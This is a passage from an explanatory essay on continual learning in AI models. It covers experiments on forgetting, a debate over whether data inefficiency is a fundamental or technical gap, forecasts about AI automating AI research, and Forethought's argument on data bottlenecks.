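where $c_i$ counts how often the new data use the slot, and $n_i$ is the number of background batches that use it, out of $N = 1{,}000$ batches of ordinary text. A slot that accounts for 2% of lookups but appears in every background batch scores zero. One that accounts for only 0.5% but appears in ten background batches scores about 0.023. For single facts, training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05% of the table.

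The researchers taught the model 1,000 quiz facts in sequence and tested it on other general-knowledge questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and train small matrices added to them.

| Method | Loss of score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| Low-rank adapters | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

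The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts. The comparison isn't quite even, because Lin and colleagues used the training algorithm that suited each method best. One version of the adapters lost only about a third of its old score when trained with the simpler algorithm they chose for the sparse method, but also learned fewer new facts. The sparse method still forgot less when all three methods used the same standard algorithm.

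Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with the memory table already in place. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory tables to a Qwen model that was already trained and had half a billion weights. This damaged the model, which needed extra training to recover. It then learned new facts and forgot less than a fully fine-tuned model did. But the fully fine-tuned model learned little in that experiment, so it was a weak baseline.

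Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in a document is the natural solution today. They hope sparse updates will also help with skills such as programming, where the right lesson is harder to look up, but they haven't tested this.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

The sleep framework's two speeds and offline rehearsal come from complementary learning systems, but it protects old knowledge differently. The cortex gradually changes its existing connections, whereas the framework freezes the old weights during consolidation and puts new knowledge in a separate expert. This approach is closer to the dendrite model, and so is training only selected memory slots.

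Separate storage makes generalisation harder because generalisation depends on overlap, as in McClelland and colleagues' sparrow example. An expert that stores a new lease rule leaves the older rules intact, but nothing in consolidation makes the model revise its general understanding of leases. Dreaming is meant to connect new and existing knowledge by activating random experts. Leaving out the random experts lowered scores on the Wikipedia questions by only 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points, so there is little evidence yet that they contribute much.

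These experiments also use models far smaller than frontier models. The largest model in the sleep paper has 8 billion weights, about 1/600 of Patel's guess for a frontier model, and the sparse-memory models are even smaller.

The longest test in the sleep paper runs to 10 million tokens, or nearly two years in the accounts department at Patel's rate. Hope's score stayed almost perfect, but only after fine-tuning for the test, which hides a few relevant facts in a huge amount of other text. Two years of bookings would contain far more to remember, and some of the rules would change in that time.

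Over such a period, experts would pile up in the slowest block, which has no slower block to pass them to. An expert with the experiments' inner dimension of 64 and an internal state of 4,096 numbers has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 64$, or about 524,000, weights. Adding one a day for a year would enlarge an 8-billion-weight model by 2.4%, so space may not be the main obstacle. The model would also have to pick the right expert from hundreds, some holding rules the company had since changed, and the sleep experiments didn't test that.

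## Whether the gaps are fundamental or technical

Everyone in this debate accepts that models need far more training data than people and that their weights normally stop changing at release. They disagree about what it would take to change this, and they use "fundamental" and "technical" to mean different things. Some who call the gaps fundamental mean that AI needs a principle of learning nobody has found yet. Others mean only that more computing, more text and larger networks won't be enough, which could be true even if the solution were a new combination of known methods. Some who call the gaps technical mean that replay, self-distillation and fast memory already work and just need a few years of engineering. Others mean that the weights can stay frozen because longer contexts and better notes will do the same job.

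Evidence for one of these claims often has little bearing on the others. By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network would reduce the text needed by only about a factor of ten. Increasing size alone therefore can't close the gap, but closing it could take either a new principle or a better training method. Whether the gap is fundamental also doesn't determine how long it will last. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that limitations such as data inefficiency would "melt away" fairly quickly once AI systems did AI research by themselves.

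### Lambert's systems problem

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded to Patel's June 2025 essay in his own newsletter, Interconnects. He called continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that people were judging models on single prompts and that hardly anyone had collected everything relevant to their job in a form a model could read. His newsletter's archive came to 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, and would already fit in some models' contexts. Lambert bet that a model given the archive, sorted by topic and with performance figures for each post, could give useful advice without any change to its weights.

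He doesn't expect such a system to learn the way people do, and he thinks human-like learning is the wrong goal. He compares the industry to engineers trying to turn the Wright brothers' aircraft into a Boeing 737, not to build a bird. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also compares AI to aircraft, which needed powerful engines and fixed wings, not flapping ones.

The best evidence for Lambert's view came a year later. GPT-6 Astra, with memory features, scored nearly perfectly in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the newest models were learning from their own notes in Epoch AI's board game by the end of 2026. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel had doubted that anyone could build up new skills by passing notes to themselves. The board game results are a counterexample, though they cover only ten rounds of one game.

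In reply to the case for context, Patel argues that much of what matters in a job, such as how the parts of an organisation fit together and which mistakes keep recurring, becomes clear only while someone is doing it. An archive of finished work leaves most of this out. He also considers frozen weights wasteful. By his estimate, AI companies spend 30–50% of their computing on answering users, and almost none of that experience improves the model. Length is also a problem, because six months in the accounts department would produce 2.7 million tokens, more than five times as many as Lambert's archive contains.

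Lambert also objects to the focus on human abilities. In a June 2026 comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he compared it to the bad career strategy of fixing one's weaknesses instead of making the most of one's strengths. He wrote that the brain proves efficient learning is possible, but that copying it might take $100 trillion of research. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but he thinks the comparison with people still helps identify what models lack. He also thinks models that combined human-like learning with their existing advantages would be "far scarier and wilder". Both could be right, because Lambert was mainly discussing what companies should build next, while Patel was mainly discussing what their models can't yet do.

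### Amodei and Douglas on an easier problem

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continal learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that the remarks left outsiders wondering what Anthropic knew.

Amodei argued from precedent when he called continual learning "another of those problems". Researchers once considered many problems in language processing fundamental, and developers overcame them by training larger models on more text. Critics said for years that models couldn't reason, and then reasoning models appeared. These precedents are a good reason to doubt any claim that a barrier is permanent, but a weaker reason to expect that scaling alone will remove this one. Larger networks still forget, and making a model larger doesn't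 make its weights update after training.

Specialists who spoke to Transformer in January 2026 were more cautious. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said Google's Nested Learning probably just made models "forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model should change and when. Liu would call the problem solved if a system could collect its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it faced, and learn from it without overwriting old knowledge. Ali Behrouz, lead author of the Nested Learning paper, also doubted that his work was enough. Google's later sleep framework meets only part of Liu's standard, because its dreaming phase still needs an outside measure of improvement.

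Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, partly agrees with both sides. He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, but thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning. The Dwarkesh Podcast summed up his October 2025 interview by saying the problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult".

### Sutskever, LeCun and Byrnes on a different kind of learner

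Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a second age of research from 2026.

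His complaint is harder to answer with notes or longer contexts than Patel's original one. A model that draws the wrong lesson from an invoice will write that lesson in its notes, as happened with the bed-frame forecasts in Continual Learning Bench. Patel found some support for this view in Amodei's remark that models may do worse with long contexts because developers trained them on shorter ones. If training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, he asked, why would practice at office tasks prepare it to build a company? Patel conceded he might be reading too much into the remark.

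A reader of Patel's June 2026 essay objected that the comparison between people and models depends on the measure. People would do far worse than models at predicting the next token, so a test based on loss would favour models. The reader suggested comparing how well each learns a language from material it is given, and on that test Gemini 1.5 Pro roughly matched a person learning Kalamang. But the model had already trained on a vast amount of text, and Sutskever's claim is about how little data people need before they can generalise.

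Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants to replace word prediction as the main learning task. He proposes systems that learn mostly from video and other sensory input, predict what will happen in abstract terms instead of pixel by pixel, and use those predictions to plan. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through their eyes as the largest language models have read. People born blind are intelligent without that visual data, which is evidence against data volume as the explanation for human intelligence. But it doesn't refute his idea that predicting the consequences of actions teaches more than predicting text.

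Steven Byrnes, who argued that no existing algorithm could learn to drive the way a teenager does, thinks the cortex uses a general learning method that AI researchers haven't found. He suspects the method is fairly simple and expects its discovery to bring sudden progress, so he doesn't take a fundamental gap as a reason to think powerful AI is far away. Richard Sutton also wants fundamentally new ideas, though he thinks forgetting can be fixed. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

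All these researchers can cite the brain as evidence that better learning is possible, since it learns from little data and keeps learning for decades. But the brain's example leaves open how hard the method is to find, and whether it would be a new principle or a combination of known ones.

### Three researchers on what could hold AI back

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve AI research and so help build better AI systems.

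Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalises well beyond that. This could happen if a general ability to learn proved very hard to train and researchers also failed to solve continual learning. Millidge thought this future unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some of the generalisation needed.

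John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with the scenario but described a less dramatic version. In his account, people are amazed by each new model and call it AGI, but after about a month it "starts to feel dumb". Each model catches up with people in some areas, but its weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking its own work, limit how useful it is overall. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make that person a hundred times more productive. Schulman said it was hard to predict how many more times this cycle would repeat.

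Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, thought that whether the gaps are fundamental or technical depended on how far today's recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If companies stayed with that recipe, he could imagine obstacles remaining even with hundreds of thousands of fast copies of an AI that was slightly better than humans at AI research. Many people assume that running so many copies would overcome every other obstacle once AI is even slightly better than humans at this research.

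None of the three said that scaling was certain to fail. Their answers suggest that the practical question is whether each new model will have fewer serious weaknesses than the last or whether a few will persist. If poor learning on the job still limits models after several more generations, that would be better evidence for a fundamental gap than anything a single model does now.

### How the forecasts have turned out

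| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met for weights, partly met for notes |
| Lambert | Better use of context in 2026, something like rapid adaptation in 2027 | First part largely met |
| Sutskever | A new age of research from 2026 | Too broad to score |
| Patel | Even odds of a human-level AI video editor by 2032 | Not yet due, and no such editor exists |
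| Karpathy | AGI still a decade away, as of October 2025 | Not yet due |

Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left. Some evidence supports it: Cursor updates a commercial model's weights several times a day, and models with frozen weights now learn from practice through their notes. But every Cursor user's copy learns the same things, and the largest model in Google's sleep experiments has only 8 billion weights. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), released on 24 November, Patel still said that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The forecast has therefore failed by the ordinary meaning of continual learning, though "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could dispute this.

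Douglas also expected robotics to start working "much, much faster than people expect". In late November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind still listed robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed among his predictions for 2027.

Lambert's forecast has done better, partly because it was more modest. The memory features that helped GPT-6 Astra in September are the kind of context management he had in mind. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) has since predicted that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, and that AI could automate pretraining research for today's kind of model in two to three years. But he expects this to make models cheaper and research easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

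### How Patel changed his mind

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and thought it would take years to solve. Six months later he was slightly more pessimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if models were close to learning like people, developers wouldn't need to put so much work into training examples and practice environments. For example, he said robot hardware is already good enough, because people quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control, yet companies have to record people picking up dishes in a thousand different homes.

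AI companies answered that they could use the laborious methods to build an AI researcher, then have a million copies of it discover how to learn efficiently. In the same essay, Patel compared this plan to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

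In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel described the plan again and asked whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could still solve the remaining research problems, but put off his answer. By 13 November he had answered in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), where he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

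The main reason was mathematics. In 2024, Patel had asked Amodei why models that knew so many fields didn't connect ideas from them to make discoveries. Two years later, models had produced hundreds of important results this way. He believes AI research rewards the same strengths, persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. As an example, he says researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many had already seen how useful attention was.

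Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. The OpenAI figure measures use rather than results, so METR's estimate is the most useful of the three.

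Patel changed his mind because he gave up the assumption that a researcher must already have the learning abilities it is trying to invent, not because the gaps had closed. His new position is logically sound, since aircraft designers don't need to be able to fly, but whether it is correct depends on what kind of problem efficient learning is. If the answer combines known ideas and shows clear gains in small experiments, today's models are well suited to finding it, but if it requires a concept as new as group theory once was, their success at proving theorems is much weaker evidence that they can find it.

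Patel expects AI researchers to have reliable measures to aim for, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second would make sample efficiency a target that software can check. But GPT-6 Astra has already scored close to the maximum in the small ARC-AGI-3 games, and Patel says it still can't edit videos as a person would. Researchers would need harder measures that are closer to learning a job.

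Critics also told Patel that someone still has to supply the training data. He replied with a study he did with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared public collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. The study is evidence only about pretraining. Developers still hire many experts for the later stages of training.

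Erdil is less convinced that AI research would speed itself up so much. In the November debate, he gave a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, better AI systems would get far more out of a fixed amount of computing and real-world data, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to the recent evidence.

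In 2025, Lambert was more optimistic than Patel. Both now expect AI to automate much of AI research within a few years, but only Patel expects this to lead to general superintelligence.

### When inefficient training pays

Patel himself argued in June 2026 that AI could do most intellectual work without closing the gaps if inefficient training were affordable. He gave the example of a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, because they could then work on only one project at a time. But an AI developer can train a model that way once and use it in billions of sessions.

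The average amount of training data behind each piece of work is

$$\frac{\text{training tokens}}{\text{pieces of work done}}.$$

A graduate who learned from 200 million tokens and then works 250 days a year for 40 years needed 20,000 training tokens per day of work. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens reaches the same ratio after 5 billion sessions, if each does a day's work. Many sessions do much less, and tokens don't measure cost, but the example shows that heavy use can offset even a 500,000-fold difference in training data.

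The argument works for tasks that many customers share, but not for the accounts department's own rule about repairs. If developers need 1,000 examples to train that rule into the weights, and the rule comes up ten times a month, the model will take more than eight years to apply it 1,000 times. The model has to get this kind of knowledge from the context or from a training method that needs far fewer examples.

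How much of most jobs consists of shared tasks depends more on the jobs than on AI. Patel thinks even software engineers face problems every day that training didn't cover, and in June he was willing to bet that demand for software engineers would be higher in 2028. Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually and stayed at roughly their current level.

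### What the mathematics results imply

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI doing excellent intellectual work while the gaps remain. Patel recalls that in 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

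Theoretical computer scientists are also having to adjust. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) describes researchers in both fields as both fascinated and uneasy, where advances on this scale would normally just excite them. Three computer scientists have circulated a survey on how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change now that AI can prove theorems better than people.

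The results in mathematics show that a system can make first-rate discoveries without learning like a person. They are much weaker evidence about learning on the job. The rules of mathematics don't change, most of what mathematicians know is in the training text, and software can check a formal proof. A model can also abandon a failed attempt and start again, losing almost nothing but the computation. The work requires no private knowledge of a particular company, and an 88-hour effort doesn't test what the model would retain a year later.

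The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI is automating proof, but that there is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so they are less necessary than people thought. He added that mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, while AI companies care mostly about whether a new method works. His reply is a good one if researchers can find better learning methods by testing many variations. Braverman wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of waiting to find out. On this view, the choice of questions depends partly on what people want.

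The demand for efficient learning isn't a new excuse for dismissing AI's success in mathematics, because Chollet made it in 2019, when language models could do very little mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to such excuses in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would be the time to panic. Many people now respond to each achievement by naming another that AI hasn't managed yet, and some critics may be tempted to say that mathematics was never a real test.

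### Forethought's case that data won't stop progress

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a shortage of data could prevent rapid progress after AI automates AI research. Forethought accepts that today's methods would need an enormous number of examples from every job. But it expects AI researchers to invent a better learning method first, inside a data centre, then use it to learn the jobs.

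The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn physics and medicine. Forethought therefore expects a learning method developed on simulated office work to transfer to real offices, even though trained networks generalise poorly.

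The paper gives four ways to reach human efficiency: better training algorithms, much better learning from context, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach. It describes the first as uncertain, because nobody has established how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved over time. According to the paper, in-context learning would probably need a context of the model's own internal "thoughts" instead of words.

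Forethought also identifies two problems that would slow progress. First, developers have improved their training data by collecting people's best work, but once models are better than people, the models have to create better examples themselves. Second, models that learn inefficiently may understand newly invented methods less well than old ones. Models understand transformers so well because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs about them, but when AI invents a replacement, nobody has written about it yet. AI can write its own teaching material, but that takes time and computing power.

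Forethought believes that these costs would apply at every stage, so they would delay progress without stopping its acceleration. If the first advance takes time $T$ and each later one takes a fraction $q$ of the time before it, the whole series takes

$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}.$$

With $T$ at 12 months and $q$ at one half, the total is 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the total rises to 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total.

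The conclusion depends on $q$ staying below 1. Forethought acknowledges that many algorithmic improvements may show their full value only in larger training runs. If so, a company with a fixed amount of computing would find each advance harder to make, and the acceleration might never begin. Forethought reasonably classes this as a computing problem, not a data problem, so its conclusion about data doesn't settle whether rapid progress will happen. Limited computing is also one of the obstacles Erdil doubts can be overcome.

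### Skills that need slow contact with the world

In his 2026 essay on learning on the job, Patel objected that much of the necessary experience doesn't exist in any data centre. He asked what training environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, or as good at building a space company as Elon Musk. A model can't restart an election, a court case or a business for practice.

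Forethought answers that companies could collect real-world data quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in that job to learn from. For skills specific to one role, AI could learn by shadowing the person in that role. Companies may refuse to share data that gives them a competitive edge, but Forethought expects many to accept agreements under which the trained model works only for them. It guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

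This is a persuasive answer for tasks whose results appear within hours or weeks. But 300 years of experience collected in four months includes at most four months of any one project, so it wouldn't show how a five-year investment that began during the recordings turned out. Companies' old records help because they show how earlier investments ended, but they seldom include everything the manager knew at the time. People have the same problem. A manager whose decisions each take five years to judge sees only eight results, one after another, in a 40-year career, and learns mostly from other people's cases.

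A better learning algorithm could learn more from each result, and thousands of copies could share results from different companies, but neither would make a result arrive sooner. If a model in an accounts department gives a struggling customer two more years to pay, it has to wait to find out whether that was a mistake, however well it learns. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues more generally that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.
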